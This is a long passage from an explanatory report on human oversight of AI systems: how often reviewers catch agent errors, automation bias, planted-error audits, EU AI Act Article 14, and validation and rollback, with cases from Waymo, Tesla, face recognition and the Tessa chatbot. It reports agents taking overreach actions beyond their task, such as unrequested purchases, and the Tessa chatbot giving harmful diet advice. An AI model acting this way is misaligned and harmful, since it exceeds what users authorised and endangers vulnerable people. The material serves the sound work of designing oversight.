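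Yan did not test approval of each action directly against automated review, but the published counts allow a rough comparison. People who approved each action blocked 142 of 238 overreach actions, and those with automated review blocked 166 of 308. The difference is 5.8 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.597 × 0.403 / 238 + 0.539 × 0.461 / 308) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −2.6 to 14.1 points. This calculation treats every decision as independent, but each participant made seven, so the real interval is wider. The experiment doesn't establish that either arrangement blocks more than the other.

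### Why the two experiments differ

Yan's and Anthropic's experiments compared different things, so Yan's results do not defend human approval against Anthropic's findings. Anthropic compared people with a classifier that could block actions, while Yan compared people who saw all 18 actions with people who saw only the ten that a model had flagged. The model in Yan's experiment could not block anything. It flagged all seven overreach actions, and people then approved them 46.1% of the time. If the system had blocked whatever the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the eleven necessary actions (the airport ride, the deletion of a promotional email and the deletion of a duplicate itinerary). These are single decisions by one model on 18 scripted actions, so they are weak evidence about how good such models are.

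The human catch rates are still far apart, at roughly 60% in Yan's first group and 14% among Anthropic's testers. Fatigue can't explain most of the gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. One unusual action can't explain it either. In Yan's first group, 88% of participants allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because they thought it useful, but leaving out that action raises the group's blocking rate to 68%, which widens the gap.

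Several explanations remain:

- Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while Anthropic's testers met one planted command among many ordinary ones.
- Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do.
- Yan described each action in plain words, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". Shell commands take more effort to understand.

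Neither experiment varied any of these, so we don't know how much each one contributes. The telephone company's clerks would read plain language, as Yan's participants did, but they would be looking for errors even rarer than those in Anthropic's experiment. The two catch rates also measure different failures. A participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, though it wasn't part of the assigned task, whereas presumably no tester wanted the dangerous command to run.

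### Approving less and watching more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked approval habits in Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose over that range, from about 5% to 9%.

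Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users don't simply stop paying attention, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more guidance. Anthropic acknowledges that software is a favourable case, because people can run the result and see whether it works.

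The report opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. The August experiment supports this argument for typical users. But someone who watches instead of approving each action can stop only actions still in progress, and human monitoring has also failed in the past.

### The safety operator in the Uber crash

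In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to brake if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the crash.

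The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's safety practices. Uber had no adequate way of countering automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that usually works. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had recently gone from two people per car to one. A second person might have noticed the operator's phone. The operator had the power to intervene and a clear instruction to watch the road, which is more than many software reviewers have, but neither prevented the crash.

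### Wrong suggestions in mammography

A wrong suggestion can mislead even a radiologist who is paying attention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

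| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases right. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the figures don't apply directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

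Taib, Partridge and colleagues ran a newer experiment with a commercial AI system, reported in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and read them again with the software six weeks later. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software had missed cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median sensitivity in those cases was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less with the software, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it.

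The same readers were better at resisting false alarms. In cases where the software marked something harmless, their specificity was 39% with the software and 21% without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, found similar resistance among experts. When the software marked aneurysms that weren't there, very experienced readers still rated 63.3% of the cases as unremarkable, the same share as without the software. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 63.3% to 23.3%.

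These studies are small, with ten and nine readers, but they suggest that a skilled reviewer can reject a wrong mark more easily than notice a missing one. A clerk reviewing the billing assistant would probably also find it easier to catch a refund to the wrong account, which appears on the screen, than a refund the assistant should have offered but didn't.

### When people and models do well together

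Automation bias can cost a screening programme some cancers and still leave it ahead. Suppose the software finds a share *a* of all cancers. On the rest, readers who use it lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. On those it finds, they gain *x* points. They find more cancers overall if

*a* × *x* > (1 − *a*) × 32.

The software found 26 of the 40 cancers (65%) in that experiment's test set, so the gain would have to exceed about 17 points. If it found 90% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points would be enough.

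Radiologists supported by AI did clearly better than radiologists alone in MASAI, a large Swedish trial. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with nearly the same rate of false alarms (1.5% and 1.4%) and 44% fewer readings. Results published in January 2026 covered cancers that came to light between screenings, which include those the readers had missed. The AI group had 1.55 of these per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, which met the trial's goal of showing that the AI group would do no worse on this measure.

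A person still read every mammogram in MASAI, and the software helped mainly by directing second readings to the cases most likely to need them. The trial tested one product with Swedish screening radiologists and measured how the radiologists and software performed together. The radiologists may well have made some errors by following the software, but if so, those errors were fewer than the cancers it helped them find.

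Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) to put results from different tasks on one scale. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the model did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the model did better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the model with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were 55% accurate, the model 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest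 this is because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the model.

This complicates the case for human review at launch, because deployers tend to choose models that perform well. But an average over all cases may understate the value of review. A company could still be better off if a clerk wrongly overrules several good replies but stops one very large mistaken refund.

The design of the experiments may also have held people back. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Results tended to be better with this feedback, though the evidence was tentative. The pattern was stronger in experiments where the model explained its answers. In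 those, person and model together fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.31 without feedback and beat it by 0.30 with feedback, although the second figure could be due to chance. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between them may be responsible.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

A deployer can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some, much as Anthropic did. The telephone company could put a reply with a known mistake into each clerk's queue at a random time every day and intercept it if the clerk approves it. With 21 clerks, a working week would produce about 100 test replies, enough to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points. Airports test luggage screeners the same way. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags, then displays a message identifying the test.

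Planted errors might also improve attention, since errors become less rare and reviewers learn immediately when they miss one. Wolfe's point about prevalence and the results of Berger and colleagues both suggest this, though neither is a test of planted errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or clerks will learn to spot them.

Another remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the model's answer. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested this along with other ways of making people think before they accept advice. These measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them least. The mammography figures suggest that readers who stuck to their first judgement would have kept a sensitivity of 71% for the cancers the software missed, but also the lower specificity of 21% in the cases where it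 raised a false alarm. The method also requires a full human judgement for every case, which is feasible for a photograph of an eye but much less so for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

People seem to engage more with an agent's plans than with its individual steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those plan rejections surely concern taste or priorities, and no published test shows how many dangerous plans people catch. An approved plan restricts the agent only if something else, such as a credential with limited permissions, stops it from departing from the plan.

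The drop in catches after 50 prompts supports limiting how much each person reviews. But reviewers caught only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so shorter sessions alone would leave most of them uncaught. In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules saw fewer prompts than people who approved each action, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for the other group. People with standing rules saw only the prompts their own rules sent them, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer prompts cause more approvals. It is still evidence against assuming that people will read more carefully just because they have less to read.

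Choosing which actions people review may help more. In its February report, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, so people who approved only those would see about one action in 125. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, so a deployer should draw up its own list of actions to review. For the billing assistant, the list might consist of refunds above a certain amount and changes to bank details.

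Dratsch, quoted in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, suggests showing users the probability behind each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence on the first two is fairly discouraging, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither the model's confidence nor its explanations made a significant difference on average.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

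Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
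- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require anyone to measure that share. A deployer could teach its clerks about automation bias and give them a stop button, and they could still miss six errors in seven, as Anthropic's testers did. There is also little reason to think that awareness alone protects people. The requirement for effective oversight could be read as demanding more, and one way for a company to show that its oversight works would be to plant errors and measure the share its reviewers catch.

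The law is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions for policing, migration and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). They would catch fewer if each relied on the other to check carefully.

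## Deciding when to reduce review and widen the context

After a launch in which clerks approve every reply, the telephone company may want to let the assistant answer alone while clerks check a sample. It may also want to give the assistant more to do, such as changing customers' phone plans. To reduce review, the company needs evidence that errors are rare enough in the current context, or that another check catches more of them than the clerks do. Anthropic made the second argument for changing the default in Claude Code. To widen the context, the company needs test results from the part it wants to add.

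### Fixing the criteria before launch

Suppose the company will accept a serious-error rate below 1%, and each week a specialist checks 300 replies thoroughly. If the true rate is 1%, a week without a serious error has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, so a single planned test would rarely mislead the company. But if a manager repeats the test every week and ends the review after the first clean one, the chance of a clean week within twelve weeks is

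1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

A manager who wants to save on staff may decide that an awkward error doesn't count. Writing down the rule for reducing review and widening the context before launch makes this harder. California's mileage thresholds for automated vehicles are an example of a rule set in advance.

For the assistant, the rule might be that clerks check only a 5% sample of replies once the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of wrong replies is below 0.5%. The rule should also state what counts as wrong, how the company will measure the clerks' performance, and the shortest period the review must cover.

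### How missed errors weaken a clean record

The 3/n rule for a run of n cases without an error assumes that somebody would have noticed every error. Let p be the true error rate and s the reviewer sensitivity. A reply is both wrong and flagged with probability p × s, so the chance that reviewers flag nothing in n replies is (1 − p × s)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p × s ≈ 3/n, and the upper bound becomes

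p ≈ 3/(n × s).

If clerks approve 3,000 billing replies and flag none, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%, assuming they catch every error. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, the bound is 0.74%, and the company would need about 22,000 unflagged replies to bring it back to 0.1%. The 13.6% figure comes from testers approving shell commands, so it only illustrates the size of the effect. The company has to measure its own clerks' catch rate by planting errors.

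That measurement is also uncertain. If clerks catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true sensitivity is probably between 30% and 50%. Cautiously assuming 30% raises the bound from 0.25% to 0.33%. Sensitivity also differs between kinds of error. If clerks catch 80% of wrong refund amounts but never notice a refund the assistant should have offered, 3,000 unflagged replies give a bound of 0.125% for wrong amounts and no bound for missing refunds.

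Errors can go unnoticed, as the case of robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses shows. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025 after a television station showed one case, and a school district in Austin documented 19. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then, and NHTSA considered it very likely that there had been similar incidents before, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo said that nobody had been injured, so injury statistics would not have revealed the problem.

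### What a small sample can miss

Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 replies in ten days and the company now reviews 1% of them. If 0.5% of replies contain an error, the 1,000 checked replies contain about five errors, and clerks who catch 40% of errors report about two. If the error rate doubles, they report about four.

Those numbers are too small to tell apart in one period. By chance alone, clerks would report four or more errors in 14% of ordinary periods, and two or fewer in 24% of periods with the doubled rate. Checking twice as many replies, or catching twice as many of the errors in the same replies, would double the expected number of reports.

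### Harms too rare to count

Severe harms can be so rare that even a complete record contains almost none. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. In the US in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need about

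3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with a true fatality rate 80% below the human rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death over 275 million miles.

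Demonstrating an improvement takes much longer if the improvement is modest. Call the human rate h and the fleet's rate r. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive, the fleet needs about

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))² miles.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. With r 20% below h, n is about 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the normal distribution is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The 275 million figure doesn't use the normal distribution, so the objection doesn't affect it.

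Another objection is that developers know more about a car than its mileage before they put it on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that the useful question is how much the driving adds to the developer's existing confidence. For example, suppose engineering tests leave a 10% chance that a car's fatality rate is twice the human rate, and a 90% chance that it is a fifth of the human rate. A car with the high rate would have an 11% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and a car with the low rate would have an 80% chance. If the car drives that far without a death, the chance that it has the high rate falls from 10% to about 1.5%, though the developer still has to justify the original 10%.

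### What Waymo's mileage can show

Waymo has now driven about as far as the RAND minimum of 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) earlier reported more than 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter and probably passed the minimum in July.

Waymo nevertheless says it has too few miles to test fatalities separately. The RAND figure uses a national average for all roads and assumes no deaths. Whether a record is free of deaths depends on which crashes count. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police statements in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so its method would count a death like this.

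The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is right, a count this low would be very unlikely unless the true reduction were at least 85%. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%. Waymo chose the comparison, but it uses legally required crash reports that other researchers can download, and the method has passed peer review.

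However, the figures combine many versions of the software, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Waymo's past service on city streets caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have, but weak evidence about the next road type or software version.

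### Widening as a new validation

Waymo opened freeways to riders in November 2025, paused freeway rides in May 2026, resumed them in July and stopped them again in November (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). Its June recall report described more than a dozen cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The company had said in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Most of those passes were presumably on city streets, and success there did not carry over to freeways.

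The November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective measures in response to similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). California's DMV now requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A few months without an incident may not be enough evidence. If the old software failed once in every 1,000 closed work zones, the new software would have to pass about 3,000 without a failure to show that it is better. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). This restores supervision only in the part of the context where the cars failed.

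For any widening, n starts again at zero for the new part. The table gives three examples.

| Addition | What the old results leave open | New test | Supervision at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city for a robotaxi | Local roads, weather and emergency practice | Miles spread across the new area | A safety driver in that city |
| A second camera for the retinal model | Sensitivity on its photographs | Patients photographed with both cameras and graded by specialists | A specialist reads every photograph from the new camera |
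| A tool for changing phone plans | When the assistant will use it | Requests that need the tool, requests that don't, and all the old billing tests | A clerk approves every plan change |

The old billing tests belong in the last row because a new tool can affect old tasks. When a customer complains about a high bill, the assistant might now move them to a cheaper plan they didn't ask for.

A software update also needs a new test, even if the context stays the same. Waymo's school-bus recall covered versions released from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025). Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up buses, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on if the software classified it as blocking the bus.

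Waymo installed a correction by 17 November 2025, but most of the known school bus violations came afterwards. NHTSA is now investigating whether the correction was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. At least one later violation involved human error. In January a car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant, who wrongly answered that the bus's signals were not active, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A test of the driving software alone would have missed this error, so a new validation has to include the people who support the system.

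### Approving a change in advance

The FDA lets makers of medical devices agree some changes before they make them. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future modifications when it first applies for authorisation. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry them out without a new application, which Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, considers particularly useful for devices that their makers expect to keep changing. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts. For the retinal model, a plan to add a camera might contain:

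- The planned modification: the model will accept photographs from one additional, named camera.
- The method for developing, validating and introducing it: the maker will photograph a stated number of new patients with both cameras, have three specialists grade the pictures, and release the change only if the upper bound on missed disease is below 15%.
- An assessment of its impact: the new camera might lower sensitivity or produce more unusable images, and the plan says how the maker will limit each risk.

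The current guidance dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and follows a version from December 2024. It covers all three main routes by which devices reach the US market.

Such a plan sets the criteria before anyone has seen the results, which protects against the maker lowering the standard after a disappointing test. It can't cover a change that nobody foresaw. Extending the retinal model to detect glaucoma as well would change its intended use, which generally requires a new review.

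### Triggers for rollback

The company should also decide in advance what will make it restore review or narrow the context. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to return automatically to the last stable version after certain critical failures, which they define beforehand. A person should analyse other failures and decide what to do. For the billing assistant, the list might look like this:

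| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to someone other than the signed-in customer | One case | Software switches off refunds immediately |
| Errors that clerks report | 17 or more in a ten-day sample | Clerks approve every reply again |
| Planted errors that clerks catch | Fewer than 30% | The company reduces each clerk's load and gives recent clean results less weight |
| Share of messages about disputed charges | 3 points above or below its share in the tests | Clerks check extra replies on that topic |
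| The supplier's language model | Any new version | The company repeats its tests before switching |

The trigger of 17 reports is based on how many errors clerks are likely to find. Every ten days, the company reviews 5% of 100,000 replies. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, that sample contains about 25 errors, and clerks who catch 40% of them report about 10. If the error rate doubles, they report about 20. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, an ordinary period has a 2.7% chance of 17 or more reports, which means about one false alarm a year. At the doubled rate, reports reach 17 in 78% of periods, and the chance of this happening at least once in two periods is about 95%.

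The assistant makes about 500 extra errors in the first ten days at the doubled rate, so severe failures need a trigger that acts after one case. The calculation also assumes that clerks keep catching 40% of errors. If that share halves while the error rate doubles, they still report 10 errors, so the company has to keep planting errors after launch to measure how many the clerks catch.

Drift in the inputs is easier to detect because the company can classify every message without a reviewer. If 10% of 10,000 daily messages normally concern disputed charges, chance moves that share by only about 0.6 percentage points either way. A rise to 13% after a price increase would be obvious within a day. Reviewers could then check the assistant's replies to those messages for more errors, which the rise alone wouldn't show.

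A trigger should use a rate as well as a count when the number of cases is growing. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Returning to the previous version helps only if the new version caused the problem. If customers have started asking different questions, the old version may do just as badly, and the company has to narrow the context instead. Waymo did this after one of its empty cars drove into a flooded section of road on 20 April 2026. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that on the same day the company changed the approved conditions for its whole fleet to exclude more situations with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, while it worked on a permanent fix. The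 exclusion evidently didn't cover every case, because floodwater stopped several cars in Atlanta the next month and Waymo paused service there.

### How long to keep the review

Reviewing a reply is worthwhile when

p × s × harm from an error > cost of the check.

If a clerk takes one minute to approve a reply, at a cost of 50 cents, and 0.5% of replies are wrong, and clerks catch 40% of the errors, the company spends $250 for each error caught. Approving every reply is then worth the money only if the average error does more than $250 of harm, and few billing mistakes do. But if 5% of replies that issue a refund are wrong, the threshold for those replies is $25, and the company has good reason to keep having clerks approve them after it has moved the rest to sampling.

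Delay can also do harm. Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can fail to show that a car is safer than human drivers even when it is, which prolongs the risks from human driving. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the question, cites a RAND model in which introducing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The argument is strong once there is good evidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, but it doesn't help a developer who is still trying to find out whether they are.

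A long review is more expensive, and it is also less informative because reviewers get tired. If reviewers catch 17% of problems, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, then 3,000 replies with none flagged give an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of problem replies. If they catch 5%, as the testers did after 50 prompts, the bound is 2%.

The best reason to keep some review for longer is that conditions change over the year. A robotaxi pilot that runs only in July may never encounter a school bus. *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo has had to pause service in several Southern states because of flash floods, while it was expanding quickly into new cities. At 10,000 conversations a day, the telephone company could collect 22,000 unflagged replies in just over two days, but those days might not include a price rise or a network failure,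 or fall in the weeks after Christmas. The company should therefore have staff keep approving refunds until the assistant has been through at least one price rise, however good the early numbers look.

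## How models come to be used outside their context, and who is responsible

The telephone company wants its assistant to stay within its limits. In many real cases, someone had a reason to exceed such limits or never accepted them. Who could have prevented the harm depends on how the model came to be used outside its intended context.

### Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Tesla's owner's manual said the steering function, Autosteer, was meant for controlled-access highways, which have no crossings. But drivers could switch it on elsewhere, even though the car's maps and satellite positioning could have identified many unsuitable roads.

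In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a truck crossing the highway. The NTSB investigates crashes but can't order a manufacturer to change anything. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for (their design domain). The other five described what they were doing, but Tesla sent no formal reply for years. Tesla told investigators that a design domain doesn't apply to this kind of system, because the driver decides where to use it. In March 2019 a second Florida driver died in much the same way, on another road with cross traffic. The NTSB found that Tesla's failure to limit the system contributed to that crash, as did the driver's inattention.

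NHTSA, which can require recalls, concluded in 2023 that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. That December Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. The update did not confine Autosteer to the roads named in the manual. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It also opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate, because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of the remedy. The crashes show that the manual failed to keep drivers to the intended context, though a count of crashes can't establish that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving on the same roads.

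In April 2019, George McGee was driving at about 62 miles per hour near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he looked down for a phone he had dropped. His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

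At trial, safety expert Missy Cummings testified that other manufacturers had already restricted their systems by location in 2019, and that Tesla had chosen not to as "a way to sell more cars" (News Anyway, *How Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Vanished and What It Cost the Company*, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in September, when the victims' side argued that the jury had enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

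Few other juries have considered the question. Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot cases in the months after the verdict, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, and in September 2026 it settled another, over a fatal collision with a parked fire truck. Some crashes blamed on Autopilot have a different cause. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver of a Tesla that hit a house in Texas, killing a woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Limiting Autopilot to certain types of road would not stop a driver from doing this.

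### Face-recognition matches as grounds for arrest

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a large collection of photographs, and the software returns the people who look most similar. Suppose it wrongly matches two people once in a million comparisons. A search of 20 million photographs would return about 20 innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the collection. If the culprit is also on the list, a person picked from it at random has a 1 in 21 chance of being guilty. Real systems rank their results, which improves the odds, but if the culprit isn't in the collection, even the closest match is innocent.

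Many departments therefore allow officers to use a match only as a lead, which they must check against other evidence. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match with no other evidence, contrary to local standards, according to Fortune (2025). Officers often failed to check alibis and ignored evidence that pointed away from the suspect. The reporters had detailed records from only 23 departments, so the findings don't show how common the practice is nationally.

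*AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests* (Durden, 2025), which summarizes the investigation, lists Florence, Kentucky, among the departments with uncorroborated matches. In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud, and he is now suing a Florence detective. According to his complaint, department policy treats a match only as a source of leads, but the detective relied on one anyway. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the check. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

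One organisation can also pass a match to another that handles it differently. In 2025 police in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a series of bank thefts. Clearview AI software licensed by West Fargo's police matched a photograph from a fraudulent identity card to Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that her complaint cites West Fargo and state policies against relying on a match alone, as well as vendor disclaimers.

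West Fargo's police reviewed the facial recognition match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Lipps's lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective then presented the match as a positive identification and obtained a warrant. She spent more than five months in jail and lost her home and car before prosecutors dismissed the charges. In March 2026, Fargo officials acknowledged errors in the investigation. If the lawsuit is right, West Fargo's police, who held the licence, respected the limit on its use, and the harm came from Fargo's police, who used West Fargo's result. A supplier or licence holder can reduce that risk by printing the restriction on every result and recording who receives it.

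A rule that requires "other evidence" is also too vague if that evidence can depend on the match. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she did not commit. Facial recognition software had matched her face, and the victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. The software had selected her because she resembled the person in the picture, and a witness may make the same mistake for the same reason. Detroit has since prohibited arrests based only on a match or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Woodruff's suit against an officer failed, although the judge called her arrest and time in jail troubling, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

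### A supplier's upgrade to Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website to help prevent eating disorders. University researchers had written its replies in advance and tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women. A program that can only return prepared replies has a very narrow context, because people can read every sentence before release.

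In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Tessa's purpose on NEDA's website stayed the same, but the researchers had not tested the AI-generated replies. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot and published its advice to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. Such advice is common in diet programmes but can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA took Tessa offline. It had already decided to close its human-staffed telephone helpline, so some of the people who might have noticed a problem or helped an affected user were about to leave.

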